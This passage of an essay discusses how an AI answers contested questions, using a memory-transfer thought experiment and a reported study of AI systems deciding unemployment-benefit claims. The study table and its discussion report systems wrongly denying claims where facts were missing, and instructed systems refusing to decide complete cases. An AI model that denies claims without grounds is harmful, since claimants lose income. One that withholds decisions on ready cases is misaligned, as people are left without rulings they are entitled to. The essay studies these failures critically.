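Ruth's sister might tell the AI that she wants to apologise for a quarrel in 1998. The AI can look for the quarrel among the 1,400 episodes that the December patient can describe. If it is there, the AI can report that the December patient remembers it and what she has said about it since. If it is among the missing 600, an apology would mean nothing to her until someone explained it. The husband may want to know whether he is still married, which is a question for a court. The sister and the husband asked the AI the same question, but it will give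 them different answers without contradicting itself.

When the AI asks a person about her purpose, she makes the value choice and can correct it by saying that she meant something else. If the AI guesses her purpose instead, it makes the choice itself, and nobody sees that choice unless the AI states its guess. A stated purpose can also be too narrow. If a thief had swapped the owner's diamond for another of equal quality, the owner could sell it for the same price, but "yes, you can still sell it" would be a poor answer to someone who had just been robbed. So the AI should also answer the original question whenever that question has a clear answer.

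Sometimes the purpose contains the contested concept. If the sister says, "I want to know whether I've lost her", the AI has learned nothing useful. It could ask what she would do differently if she had lost her. She may have an answer, such as cancelling the birthday party, or she may only want to know.

### "More facts needed"

An AI can also decline to decide when the facts don't yet support a decision. Today's systems are bad at this unless someone makes them work step by step. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested such systems on claims for unemployment benefit in Colorado. Officials there must establish facts such as why someone left a job, and the two sides often disagree or leave things out. Errors can do serious harm, as in 2015, when an automated system in Michigan falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud.

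Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions with help from the state's labour department and its training materials. In 56 per cent of them, they left out one to four facts that the law requires, so the right answer was "inconclusive". Every system received the same statutes and official guidance. The table shows how often each system gave the right answer.

| | Complete cases | Inconclusive cases |
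|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |
| GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions | 68% | 90% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% |

The four systems given an ordinary prompt averaged 15 per cent on the inconclusive cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ruled the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 such cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Detailed instructions to withhold a decision when information was missing made GPT 5.2 much better at abstaining, but it also refused to decide many cases where nothing was missing.

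SPEC is the procedure that Afane and colleagues designed, and it used the same Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had scored 8 per cent. One copy of the model lists what the law requires. Another marks each item as satisfied or unaddressed, and quotes the passage that satisfies it. A third reviews the marks and can overturn them. In symbols, R is the set of requirements and F the facts of the case, and the gap is

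G = {r ∈ R : F does not satisfy r}.

SPEC decides only if no important gap remains. Otherwise, it lists the missing facts. When a single copy did all three jobs, accuracy on inconclusive cases fell from 89 to 75 per cent.

Afane and colleagues cite another study in which real officials sought more facts in 87 per cent of claims, and they suggest that SPEC's advantage would be even greater in practice. They are probably right about the systems that had no special instructions. But if 87 per cent of cases were inconclusive and the scores stayed the same, GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions would be right about 87 per cent of the time, close to SPEC's 89. A program that answered "more facts needed" to every claim would also be right 87 per cent of the time. How a system handles the other 13 per cent of claims would matter a good deal, because those claims are ready for a decision and the people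 who made them need the money.

The method suits a clinic that works under a fixed rule. If the law requires more than half the memories and no second copy, the AI would mark the first requirement as met and the second as unaddressed, and tell the official to ask the firm in writing whether it kept the data. The legislature made the value choice in public when it wrote the rule, and a later legislature can change it.

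The sister has no such rule, and she and her brother-in-law disagree about what belongs in R. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that they made their inconclusive cases by removing facts, and that in real cases people may dispute whether a fact is relevant. If the sister thinks that only living tissue counts, nothing the firm says about the data can change her verdict, and "not yet" would keep her waiting for a letter that doesn't matter to her. The AI should say which missing fact could change which verdict. If no fact could, it should tell her so, because "more facts needed" would be false.

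Abstaining also has consequences while people wait. A claimant whose case is inconclusive may go without income, and the December patient may be unable to use Ruth's bank account to pay the rent. Whoever decides what happens in the meantime makes a value choice. The family can reverse it later, but they can't recover months of missed payments. The clinic could settle the interim rules with banks and insurers before operating on anyone, and print them on the consent form so Ruth can read them while she can still refuse.
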